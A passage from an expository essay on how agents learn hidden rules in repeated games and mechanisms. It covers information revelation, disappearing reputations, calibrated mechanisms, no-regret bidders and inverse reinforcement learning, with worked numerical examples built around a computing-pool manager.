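The result is about long games. In a short one, the informed player can earn more than the envelope, as the manager did by using her secret on the last day. Neyman shows that if no payoff is larger than 1 and the secret has d equally likely values, this extra is at most √(2 ln d / n) per round over n rounds. For 100 values, the limit is 0.30 after 100 rounds, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.03 after 10,000. The proof again relies on counting information, since the rounds together cannot reveal more than the secret contains.

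Impatience has a similar effect to a short horizon. If the manager values each day at less than half of the day before, she would rather take 1/2 immediately than 1/4 a day for ever. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the theorem to any payoff that depends only on the long run, meaning that changing a finite number of rounds would not affect it. The most the informed player can guarantee is still the envelope, and she needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Discounted payoffs are not in this class. Even within it, the uninformed player may have no single strategy that holds her to the envelope, and may need to know her strategy to do so.

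The secret also has to stay the same. Renault describes a version of the inspection game in which the right cluster can change overnight and only the manager sees the change. If the cluster stays the same from one day to the next with probability a, and a is between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is a/(4a − 1). When a is 1/2, the manager in effect has a new secret every morning, so she can use it fully and earn 1/2 a day indefinitely. When a is 2/3 she earns 0.4, and when the secret never changes she is back to 1/4. The value is surprisingly hard to calculate for most secrets that change only occasionally, and Renault's survey leaves the case of a = 0.9 as a question for the reader.

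Finally, the team has to see something that depends on what the manager does. If inspections were invisible, and the team learned nothing from penalties either, she could go to the right cluster every day and earn 1/2 for ever. If the team gets only noisy reports of where she went, the theorem still holds, but non-revealing behaviour now includes anything that produces the same pattern of reports whatever the secret is. Her extra earnings in a game of T rounds may then shrink only in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), instead of 1/√T. Between 1,000 rounds and a million, they would fall tenfold instead of roughly thirtyfold. Noise lets her profit from the secret for longer, but she still cannot choose freely for ever unless it makes her choices completely indistinguishable.

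### Why a concealed type comes out

The inspector in Aumann and Maschler's game can keep her secret by ignoring it. It is harder for a designer to hide what kind of player she is, because she has to keep acting against her own immediate interest. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player who faces a succession of opponents, each of whom plays once but can see the public record. Her opponents do not know whether she is a *commitment type*, who always acts in the same way, or a *normal type*, who does whatever benefits her most over time.

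Their example applies to a pool of machines that serves visiting teams. Every night the manager either maintains the machines or skips maintenance. The next visiting team then decides whether to trust the pool with a long job, without knowing which the manager did.

| | Visitor trusts the pool | Visitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Manager maintains | manager 2, visitor 3 | manager 0, visitor 2 |
| Manager skips | manager 3, visitor 0 | manager 1, visitor 1 |

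A visitor should trust the pool if the chance of maintenance is above one half. But whatever the visitor does, the manager gains 1 by skipping maintenance, so in a single round with no doubt about her type, she would skip it and the visitor would not trust her. Visitors see only whether the machines got through the day without crashing, not whether the manager maintained them. In this example, the machines get through the day without crashing 90% of the time after maintenance and 60% of the time without it.

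At first, a normal manager can benefit from visitors' doubt about her type. With these crash rates, a patient manager could average at most about 1.67 a round in equilibrium if visitors knew her type. If they think she might be bound to maintain every night, an earlier result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine guarantees her close to 2, provided she is patient enough. A designer who expects to leave in a few years might therefore be content with concealment.

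But Cripps and colleagues prove that if the manager is normal, the visitors' belief that she is the commitment type falls to zero with probability 1 in any equilibrium. The belief cannot settle above zero, because the visitors would then be unable to use the record to tell the two types apart. They would have to expect the normal manager to maintain the machines as reliably as the committed one, so they would trust her. But once beliefs have settled, one more crash hardly changes them, so a normal manager could skip a night of maintenance, collect 3 instead of 2 and lose almost nothing. She would do it again, so the visitors' expectation would be wrong.

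Noise slows learning in the cut-off puzzle, but here it can help visitors find out whether the manager is bound to maintain the machines. If they could inspect the maintenance log, a single missed night would cost her their trust, and fear of that could keep her maintaining the machines for ever. Visitors might then never learn whether she had to do it or was merely prudent. Because even maintained machines sometimes crash, visitors can put the effects of a missed night down to bad luck. This tempts her to miss more nights, until visitors can tell from the record of crashes that she isn't bound to do the maintenance.

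The proof requires that every public signal be possible after every action, so that no single crash is conclusive, and that there be enough signals to identify the action from their frequencies. If crashes were equally common with and without maintenance, the visitors could not learn anything from them. The visitors must also have one clear best response to the committed behaviour, and a normal manager must want to abandon that behaviour. If maintenance were already profitable for her, both types could maintain the machines for ever and the visitors would not need to know which type they had. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) study the harder case where the manager cannot tell what her visitors believe, and find that the reputation disappears there too.

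The manager's type also has to stay fixed. If the pool quietly replaced its manager every so often, visitors could never be sure that the old manager's record applied to the new one. Cripps and colleagues think that models of lasting reputation should include some source of new doubt like this. In models with a different starting point, hidden types may also stay hidden. The types in *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) are all rational rather than committed, with different costs, and in its equilibria the other players may never learn which type they are facing.

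The theorem also doesn't specify how long this takes, which can vary enormously. Suppose visitors start out thinking it equally likely that the manager maintains the machines every night or skips every night. If she always skips, each day's record adds an average of about 0.45 bits of evidence against her, and visitors can expect to reach odds of 100 to 1 in roughly 15 days. If they instead compare perfect maintenance with skipping one night in thirty, the share of days without a crash falls only from 90% to 89%. Reaching the same odds then takes about 8,500 days, or more than 23 years, and the machines will probably have been replaced by then.

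## What a designer can still achieve with a rule used many times

A designer who expects agents to learn her secret can allow for that when she chooses the rule. Doval and Smolin work out how much she can still achieve. In their model, the agent knows the form of the rule but not the *state*, a fact that affects what the rule does and that only the designer knows. The state might be the level of demand or a lender's view of the credit market. It can also be which of several rules is in force, as with the cut-off in the computing pool.

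Suppose an agent has used the rule long enough to test every option. She can then make a table showing the chance of each outcome under each option. In the pool, the table would give the answer to every request from 1 to 100. A rule is *calibrated* if agents who already have this table would still choose to take part and truthfully report what only they know, such as how many hours they need. This must hold for every kind of agent and every table the rule could produce.

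The pool's secret cut-off fails the test because a team that had the table would ask for 60 hours even when it needed only 20. A rule that depends more on the state can produce a larger number of different tables, so the designer has more conditions to meet.

Some designers publish the table themselves. Doval and Smolin note that online marketplaces tell sellers how likely a sale is at each price and transport companies tell passengers how likely an upgrade is at each bid. A passenger can then choose a bid sensibly without knowing how many seats are empty.

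### What the seller's secret was worth

Doval and Smolin's seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high. From a buyer who comes once, the seller earns 3/4 on average, which is the good's full average value, since half of buyers value it at 1 and half at 1/2. If the buyer can return, the seller still earns only 3/4 in total, because nobody pays after the first round.

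A buyer who knows the price will pay it only if she values the good at least that much. In the long run, the seller can therefore do no better than to charge the ordinary monopoly price in each state. When demand is low, a price of 1/2 sells to everybody and earns 1/2, while a price of 1 sells to one buyer in three and earns 1/3. When demand is high, a price of 1 sells to two buyers in three and earns 2/3, more than the 1/2 from the lower price. Charging 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high earns an average of (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 7/12, or about 0.58 a round.

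| Seller's policy | Average revenue per round |
|---|---|
| Free or 1.5, buyer comes once | 3/4 |
| Free or 1.5, buyer can return for ever | 0 in the long run |
| Monopoly price in each state | 7/12 |
| Same price whatever the demand | 1/2 |

The seller still gains 1/12 a round from knowing the level of demand, but nothing from hiding it. This leaves the seller 1/6 a round worse off than under the one-time scheme. Half of that amount goes to buyers who value the good at 1 and pay only 1/2 when demand is low. The other half is lost entirely, because buyers who value the good at 1/2 don't buy it when demand is high.

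The one-time scheme uses an idea from auction theory. As *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) recounts, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that an auctioneer can take the bidders' entire surplus if the parties' private signals are sufficiently correlated. The result requires bidders to take part whenever they expect to break even, and it generally fails if no bidder may end up with a loss. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) gives a single-buyer example in which the seller takes the full surplus with a rule that does not reveal the seller's signal. Repeated use makes it hard to keep the signal hidden and to keep the buyer willing to risk a loss, because the buyer learns the signal and can walk away from a bad price.

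### Disclosing first

The seller's example illustrates a general result. Agents have *private values* if the state doesn't affect how much they benefit from a given outcome, as when a buyer would value the good at 1 whatever the level of demand. Doval and Smolin's first theorem applies to any number of such agents and any aim of the designer. It shows that, under the calibration requirement, she can do no better than to use in each state the rule that would be best if everybody knew the state, so she loses nothing by being fully transparent.

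Secrecy lets a designer average over states. The buyer will risk a price of 1.5 because she might get the good free instead. Calibration requires the rule to be acceptable in each state separately, so a free good in one state can no longer make up for a bad price in another.

The second theorem also covers agents who care about the state, but only one at a time. The designer can achieve any outcome of a calibrated rule by first disclosing something about the state, perhaps only a hint, and then using a rule that ignores the state. To find the best policy, she can work out the best ordinary rule for each belief the agent might hold, and then choose which beliefs to create. This last step uses the same concave envelope as Aumann and Maschler's theorem.

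In the seller's case, let μ be the probability that demand is high. A price of 1/2 always earns 1/2, and a price of 1 earns (1 + μ)/3, so the seller's best revenue is the larger of the two. Plotted against μ, this revenue stays flat until μ = 1/2, then rises to 2/3 at μ = 1. A straight line between the graph's endpoints lies above it everywhere in between, with a height of 7/12 when μ = 1/2. The buyer knows the state at the endpoints, so full disclosure is best.

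### When a partial secret pays

Full disclosure can be a mistake if buyers disagree about which state is better. In another of Doval and Smolin's examples, a good comes in two equally likely versions, L and R, and there are three equally likely types of buyer.

| | Type 1 values it at | Type 2 values it at | Type 3 values it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version L | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Version R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

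If buyers know the version, the seller's best price is 2 for either version. Two of the three types buy, so the average revenue is 1.33. If buyers know nothing about the version, the three types value the good at 1.5, 2 and 2 on average, and the seller can charge all of them 1.5.

The seller can earn still more by giving a hint. If the version is R, the seller says nothing. If it is L, the seller tosses a coin once to decide whether to reveal the version or never mention it. A buyer who hears nothing should then assign R a probability of 2/3. The three types value the good at 1.67, 2 and 1.67, so a price of 1.67 sells to everybody. The seller stays silent three-quarters of the time, so the average revenue is 3/4 × 1.67 + 1/4 × 1.33, or about 1.58. The best one-time rule earns 1.67, but it requires type 1 to pay 1 in either case and receive the good only if it is version R, which a buyer who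 learned that the version was L would refuse to do.

Vagueness helps here because it brings the buyers' valuations closer together, so one price suits almost all of them. Vagueness would not have this advantage if every state ranked the buyers in the same order. Doval and Smolin show that full disclosure is always among the best policies when there is one agent, the ranking is the same in every state, and there are no lotteries over what the agent receives.

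The model also assumes that agents observe what they receive but not how much they benefit from it. A type 1 buyer who pays 1.67 for version L gets something worth 1 to her. If she notices, she learns the secret from the good and stops buying. The partial secret is therefore most plausible for things that buyers can't easily judge even after using them, which might include some advertising and much professional advice.

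### Experiments and quotas

The third theorem connects calibration to actual repetition. It concerns an agent who faces the same rule forever and cares only about her long-run average payoff. Doval and Smolin prove that a designer can bring about exactly the same outcomes with this agent as with the two-step rules. She can experiment without lowering her average, because a finite number of bad rounds has no effect on an average over infinitely many. Her belief about the state eventually settles, after which she learns nothing new from the outcomes. She may never complete the whole table, but she learns enough to do as well as if she had.

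According to the fourth theorem, a rule that depends on the agent's history gives the designer more control over what agents do but no better way to hide the state. Suppose an agent needs a machine badly on half of all days and only slightly on the rest, and the designer wants to give it to her on the days of great need. If the designer just asks, the agent will claim great need every day. If the designer allows such claims on only half of the days, a false claim today means the agent goes without a machine on a day when she needs it more. The designer can also shut out anyone who once refuses to take part, so the arrangement has to benefit the agent on average but not every day.

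To get teams to ask for what they need, the pool's manager could use such a quota instead of a secret rule. A public limit on how often each team may make a large request would give teams a reason to save those requests for heavy work. She would need to estimate how often each team has heavy work, but that is probably easier than estimating what it needs on a particular day. Charging for hours might also work. Doval and Smolin show that when the designer can use payments, a fixed rule can achieve every allocation that history-dependent rules can.

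### Several agents

With several agents, each learns only how her own choices affect her own outcomes. Even if they pooled what they had learned, they might not know how the rule responds to every combination of their choices. The designer can also privately give different hints to different agents. Doval and Smolin show that any calibrated rule for several agents amounts to private hints followed by a suitable rule for each agent, but some such arrangements reveal less than a calibrated rule would. They leave open the exact limits and how several agents would experiment at once.

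For one important class of auctions, they find that secrecy has no value even when bidders take part only once. Their example is an advertising platform that knows how often users click each advertiser's ads. The platform benefits from having these data, but it can do equally well by sharing them with the bidders and running the best auction in each case. This requires, among other technical conditions, that each advertiser's private information be independent of the platform's data. The seller's example doesn't meet this condition, because the state of demand indicates what the buyer is likely to pay. A platform whose data indicated how much each advertiser could afford might therefore gain more by keeping the data secret, at least from advertisers who took part only once.

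### Patience, change and commitment

An infinitely patient agent is an extreme case. An agent who expects to return only five times may decide not to test an option that will probably go badly, and the theorems do not estimate how long learning takes. In the seller's example, impatience hardly matters because the first price reveals everything. If the seller could use the one-time scheme in the first round and monopoly prices afterwards, the seller would earn an extra 1/6 in total from the secret (3/4 minus 7/12), however long the buyer stayed. The secret might be worth much more if agents needed hundreds of experiments to find it.

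The state also has to stay the same. If the level of demand and the buyer's valuation were both redrawn each round, and the buyer had to agree to buy before seeing the price, she would expect to break even every round and the seller could earn 3/4 a round indefinitely.

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, allow the state to change in any way. In their main example, a company designs a trial for each new drug and a regulator decides whether to approve it. Neither knows the drug's quality at first, but both learn it before the next drug arrives. If a third of drugs are good and the trial identifies them perfectly, the regulator approves a third. If the trial also passes half of the bad drugs, two-thirds of all drugs pass. Half of those are good, so the regulator might as well approve them all. They show that a designer can learn to do about as well as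 this in the long run without knowing the share of good drugs in advance, provided the agent makes full and consistent use of whatever she knows. The regulator can't tell from earlier drugs which of the drugs that pass are bad, so the vague trial can keep working. Collina, Roth and Shao, in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, revisit the approach with an agent who also plans ahead.

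*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* considers agents whose private abilities and objectives change over time and whose actions the designer may not see. It finds that full disclosure is not always best for the designer.

Commitment is perhaps the hardest assumption to meet, because a designer learns from agents while they learn from her. Columbia Business School's *How can economic mechanisms remain effective in a world of constant change?* gives the example of a ride-sharing company, which would have to keep its original pricing strategy whatever it learned about how much a customer would pay. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) calls a mechanism stable if the information it generates still justifies using it. By that standard, the pool's cut-off is unstable if the manager concludes from a year of requests that another number would be better.

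When a seller can't commit to future prices, buyers also have a reason to hide how much they value the good. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who can change the price every round and a buyer whose valuation stays the same. A buyer who plans ahead may refuse a price she would otherwise accept, so that the seller thinks she values the good less and lowers the price. Earlier work found that if all buyers do this and are reasonably patient, the seller may give the good away every round.

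That outcome no longer holds once some buyers naively accept any price below their valuation. Patel and colleagues find other equilibria in which the seller earns a substantial share of the revenue that commitment would bring, even if naive buyers are very rare. With only two rounds, though, a few naive buyers can reduce the seller's revenue. Buyers who plan ahead then refuse more often, because a refusal is more believable when it may come from someone who truly values the good less.

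*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) finds that a designer's ability to keep her promises doesn't help her if nobody knows about it, because the outcome is the same as if she had the least commitment power that agents thought possible.

### Bidders who learn by trial and error

Doval and Smolin's agent reasons perfectly, but many advertisers now leave their bidding to software that learns from results. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reports plenty of evidence that bids in frequent online auctions cycle and look more like the output of algorithms than an equilibrium.

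*Regret* is how much less a learner has earned than the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the designer's behaviour never changes, any such algorithm eventually responds about as well as a fully informed agent would. Simple software can therefore do, in the long run, much of what an infinitely patient buyer does in the theorems.

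A designer can exploit such software by changing her behaviour. Hartline illustrates this with a game between a leader and a learner. The game includes a small bonus, which we set at 0.01.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | leader 0, learner 0.01 | leader −2, learner −1 | leader −2, learner 0 |
| Leader plays Down | leader 0, learner −1 | leader −2, learner 1 | leader 2, learner 0 |

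Against a learner who knew her strategy and responded as well as possible, the leader could not average more than 0. Suppose instead the learner favours whichever action would have earned the most so far, as many standard algorithms do. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds, bringing the totals to 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. She then switches to Down, and within about five rounds Left loses its lead and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes the rest of the game to recover from the first 500 rounds. The leader collects 2 a round for about 495 rounds, or about 990 in all. The learner finishes with about 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have earned more over the whole game.

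Some algorithms use a stricter standard called *swap regret*, which is calculated separately for the rounds in which the learner chose each action. Over the rounds in which the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 495 more, so an algorithm that kept its swap regret low would have switched much sooner. Hartline shows that no leader can keep exploiting such learners in games where everyone's payoffs are known.

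The same weakness appears in auctions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) recounts how Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller who knows a bidder uses one of several common no-regret algorithms can keep changing the auction format until the bidder has paid everything the items were worth to her. The seller can do this without hiding old rules. In Zhao's own model, bidders see the full format at the end of every round, and the seller's advantage comes from changing it before they have adjusted.

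Zhao's remedy changes what the algorithm learns. The bidder ranks her possible valuations from low to high, and the algorithm learns what share of them to assign to each bid, always matching higher bids to higher valuations. If every bidder does this, with any no-regret algorithm, the seller's average revenue can't stay above what the best one-off auction would earn, even if the format changes every round. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls algorithms with this protection *strategically robust*. The guarantee requires that a higher bid never reduce the chance of winning and that a bid of zero cost nothing, which is true of most auctions in use. However, advertisers may not get to choose such an algorithm. Many marketplaces supply bidding software to their customers, and a marketplace that profits from high bids has little reason to supply software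 that limits its revenue.

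## How much of a rule can be reconstructed

A team that joins the computing pool after a year doesn't have to search for the cut-off of 60 hours if it can see what the other teams request. It will notice that they ask for 60 hours every day and never for 61. It can then guess that asking for 61 has some bad consequence, without having suffered it.

Agents can therefore learn about a rule from their own payoffs, as a team did in the week-long search for the cut-off, or from the behaviour of agents who have already adapted, as the newcomer does. The newcomer loses nothing by watching others, but its evidence is indirect, because it sees only what they do and has to work out why.

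Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem for a single agent in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning takes a *reward function*, which specifies how much an agent gains from each step, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. In the pool, a team's reward combines the value of its machine-hours with whatever the rule adds or subtracts. A newcomer who knows roughly what an hour is worth can attribute the rest of the inferred reward to the rule.

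### Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Ng and Russell found that an agent's behaviour is typically optimal for a large set of reward functions. One of them is zero everywhere, which would make a team's request for 60 hours as good as any other action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of observation can rule this function out, because any behaviour is optimal under it. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding 5 to each, also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. These two changes are fairly harmless, because the first only changes the units and the second adds a sum that the agent gets whatever it does.

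A less obvious one comes from *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Let s be the agent's situation before it takes action a, and s′ its situation afterwards. Give every situation an arbitrary number Φ, and let γ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit tomorrow. The new reward is then

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

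For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for a team that is holding machines and 0 for one that is not. Compared with the old rule, the new one adds 9 units to a team's reward when it takes machines, subtracts 1 for each further day it keeps them and subtracts 10 when it returns them. A team that returns its machines tomorrow gains 9 today and loses 10 tomorrow, which is worth 9 today. If it keeps them a day longer, it loses 1 tomorrow and 10 the day after, which are worth 0.9 and 8.1 today, or 9 in total. This works like a loan of 9 units at an interest rate the team considers fair, so the team has no reason to change what it does. Someone who watched only its behaviour could not tell which rule was in force.

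The same cancellation happens for any Φ. Each step of a plan takes away what the previous step added, so all plans that begin in the same situation gain or lose the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards other than shaping and positive rescaling can alter the best behaviour in some environment.

### Rules that agents need not tell apart

A single fixed environment leaves even more doubt about the rule, because a certain penalty and a random one can have the same average. Suppose the pool grants oversized requests but penalises them. Under one rule, the penalty is 1 unit for each oversized request. Under another, an inspector checks one request in a hundred at random, and the penalty is 100 units if that request is oversized. The average penalty is the same, so teams that care only about averages will make the same requests under both rules.

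Rules like these are *payoff-equivalent*, meaning that they differ but make the same behaviour optimal, so an agent need not know which one it faces. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose a general test, under which ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for that purpose. They apply the test to many kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action, assuming an unlimited supply of each. Most kinds are enough to work out the best behaviour in the same environment, though few identify the true rewards.

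The guarantee can fail as soon as the environment changes. If the inspector starts checking one request in ten, an oversized request still costs 1 unit under the flat fee but now costs 10 on average under the fine. A newcomer who assumed the wrong rule would misjudge the cost tenfold. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of what happens next have changed, the old behaviour may place no limit on what an action is now worth. Their proof requires that rewards can depend on what happens after the action, as a fine depends on an inspection.

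Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect the problem to economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. A model fitted to people's past decisions may fail when policy changes, because those decisions were responses to the old policy. An observer who only wants to imitate the teams can use any rewards that fit their behavior, but predicting how they would respond to a new inspection rate requires the actual rewards.

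### What varied conditions reveal

Changed conditions can also resolve the ambiguity. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square called x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. Both explanations fit every move it makes. The experimenter then rearranges the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If the agent now goes to y, y must be rewarding, and the distances give some idea of how its reward compares with x's.

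An experimenter who could design any environment would need only a few to work out an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's method first has the agent choose between paired situations, many pairs at a time, and the ones it prefers go on to the next round. With 100 situations, about seven rounds find the best and another seven the worst. For each remaining situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds of the gamble, the experimenter can halve the range of possible rewards each time, so seven more rounds determine every reward to within 1% of the gap between best and worst. The total is 21 experiments, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations and of the precision required.

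Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even with the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough. Their agent likes some variety, so it takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. This is more informative than an agent who always takes the best action, but a single environment still leaves gaps. Suppose there are five situations with four possible actions in each, which makes 20 unknown rewards. The frequencies of the four actions add up to 1 in each situation, so they supply only three independent numbers apiece, or 15 altogether. Five numbers remain free, one for each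 situation. They represent how much the agent expects to earn from that situation onwards. Let π(a|s) be the frequency of action a in situation s, λ the agent's taste for variety and E[v(s′)] the average of v over what may happen next. Then for any choice of the values v, the reward

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The last two terms are another case of shaping.

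Suppose an observer can watch two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. The observer could not detect the pool's hidden loan before because a team with a discount factor of 0.9 considered its terms fair. An impatient team, which values a unit tomorrow at only 0.5 today, would receive 9 units now for a repayment it values at 5, so it would take machines it had no use for to get the loan. The observer can therefore tell whether the loan exists by checking whether impatient teams take machines they don't need. Cao and colleagues prove that watching two such agents, or one agent in two sufficiently different environments, is generally enough to identify the rewards up to a constant.

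In practice, if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can become large errors in the reconstructed rewards. Two environments also cannot determine the rewards if shaping the rewards differently in each makes them identical, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

### Agents who may be planning badly

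These results assume that the observer knows how agents turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner produces the behaviour that the observer sees. For example, a team that asks for 60 hours of machine time every day may want machine time and plan well, hate it and plan so perversely that it gets as much as it can, or want nothing and simply have the habit of asking for 60.

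Watching the team in more environments may not help, because a perverse planner with reversed goals behaves like a good planner in all of them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing both the goals and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. Among the simplest explanations is that the team merely has a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. They acknowledge that this argument is mostly qualitative, but the point about minus signs doesn't depend on it. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and can't get these assumptions from observation alone.

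This objection seems well-founded but less damaging to reconstructing the pool's rule than to the study of human values. A newcomer can reasonably assume that other teams want machine-hours, because that is why anyone joins. It can also check its conclusion by asking for 60 hours and seeing whether it gets them. An outside observer has no payoffs of its own, so it has to rely on the assumption.

In a milder and probably common version of the problem, agents have adapted to a rule that doesn't exist. If enough taxpayers had believed Aczel's claim about a caution point at 52%, many small businesses would have kept their deductions just below it. A newcomer who studied their returns would have found good evidence of a penalty at 52%, whether or not the IRS formula contained one.

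### Recovering a payoff rule from actions alone

When several agents affect one another's results, the corresponding problem is *inverse game theory*, which looks for payoffs that would make the observed strategies an equilibrium. Here too, a game that pays everybody zero fits any behaviour. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) makes the common assumption that the payoffs have a known form with a few unknown numbers. It treats the search for those numbers as a contest in which one side proposes values and the other looks for players who could have earned more by acting differently. If the first side proposed a cut-off of 80 for the pool, the second would object that every team asking for 60 was giving up 20 hours. It would have no such objection to a cut-off of 60. For a large class of games, the method finds such values in a time that grows only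 polynomially with the size of the problem. It also predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method.

At equilibrium, though, agents' actions no longer do much to distinguish one rule from another. An and Du therefore use the actions agents take while they are still learning. Their method, DIML (differentiable inverse mechanism learning), is given every agent's actions but none of their payoffs. It represents the hidden rule as a neural network that turns the agents' joint actions into a payoff for each agent, starting with a guess at the rule.

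For each agent and each round, DIML uses the guessed rule to calculate what the agent would have earned from every action available to it, given what the others did. These are its *counterfactual payoffs*. DIML then feeds them into a model of learning called *logit-Q*. Each agent keeps a score Q for every action, and after round t it moves each score part of the way towards the latest payoff u:

Q(t+1) = (1 − α)Q(t) + αu(t).

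The learning rate α determines how far an action's score, Q(a), moves after each outcome. The agent then picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)). It nearly always picks the highest-scoring action when β is high, and often picks others when β is low. The model can also include a small chance ε of acting at random.

Suppose a team chooses between a small and a large request, and both scores start at 0. One candidate rule implies that the large request would have earned 2 and the small one 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the scores become 0.2 and 0.1, which gives the team a 55% probability of making the large request next. A second candidate, with the two payoffs reversed, implies 45%. If the team makes the small request, the second candidate fits that choice slightly better. One round is very weak evidence, but DIML adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the observed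 choices over all agents and rounds. The total is the *log-likelihood* of the candidate rule, and DIML keeps adjusting the neural network to raise it.

In this model, agents react to what every alternative would have earned, whereas a team in the pool learns only whether the request it made succeeded. The method would need a different learning model for agents with so little information.

### What the choice shares identify

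An and Du's first theorem covers a simpler case, in which an agent responds directly to its current payoffs. Given the others' actions, it picks a with probability P(a), which is exp(βu(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all its actions. For any two actions a and a′, the sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

P(a)/P(a′) = exp(β[u(a) − u(a′)]).

Taking logarithms gives

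u(a) − u(a′) = (1/β) ln[P(a)/P(a′)].

If β is known, the choice shares therefore determine every difference between payoffs. They can't determine the payoffs themselves, because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the ratios between shares. If β is unknown, the shares determine the differences only up to a common scale.

Suppose a team makes the small request 80% of the time and the large one 20% of the time, and β is 2. The ratio is 4, its natural logarithm is 1.39, and half of that is 0.69, so the small request must be worth 0.69 units more than the large one. If a newcomer also knows that the large request would be worth 1 unit more without any penalty, it can infer an average penalty of about 1.69 units, even though it has never been penalized. The estimate of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.13 with 100 observed choices and about 0.013 with 10,000.

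The agent's mistakes make this possible. A team that always made the better request would reveal which request was better, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues find the same with people who compare two courses of action. Given enough comparisons, someone who errs more often when the two are close in value reveals more than someone who never errs.

### How well it worked, and when it failed

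An and Du tested DIML on simulated agents under four kinds of rule.

| Hidden rule | Agents | Actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Random neural network | 4 | 5 |
| Tolls that rise with congestion | 3 | 7 |
| Subsidies for contributions to a public good | 3 | 7 |
| Random neural network that depends only on how many agents chose each action | 40 to 300 | 10 to 40 |

The researchers compared DIML with a method that estimates a separate payoff for every combination of actions, and with one that is given the rule's form and estimates only its numbers. They also tested a version of DIML that was given the wrong learning settings, such as the wrong β. They measured how accurately each method recovered payoff differences, and how well its rule predicted behaviour after the agents' learning settings changed.

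With four agents and a random rule, DIML did best on both measures. The method that learned a separate payoff for each combination of actions improved at first and then stalled, although it could in principle represent any rule. With tolls and subsidies, the method that was given the form of the rule reduced its error in the payoff differences to almost nothing, and DIML was competitive without that information. In the largest games, listing every combination of actions is impossible, but DIML only needs a payoff for each action an agent could have taken, which is 12,000 payoffs a round for 300 agents with 40 actions each. Its errors in payoff differences stayed very small at every size, but its predictions of joint behaviour became less accurate as the number of agents grew.

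The version with the wrong learning settings did badly everywhere, especially at predicting behaviour under new settings. The 80–20 example helps show why. An observer who believed that β was 1 would infer a payoff difference of 1.39, twice the true one, and would still reproduce the 80–20 split. But if the teams became more careful and β rose to 4, the observer would expect one request in 257 to be large, when the true figure would be one in 17.

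This failure is worrying because the error was fairly mild. The agents still learned in the general way DIML assumed, and only the settings were wrong. People may learn in quite different ways. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that most methods assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, whereas much research finds that people discount short delays more steeply than long ones and often care about risk. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrank as the model improved. They don't expect any model to be free of such mistakes. With DIML, an observer who understands how the agents learn can recover a hidden payoff rule from their actions alone, but An and Du add that the agents must also explore enough and the rule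 must stay the same.

### What the remaining ambiguity protects

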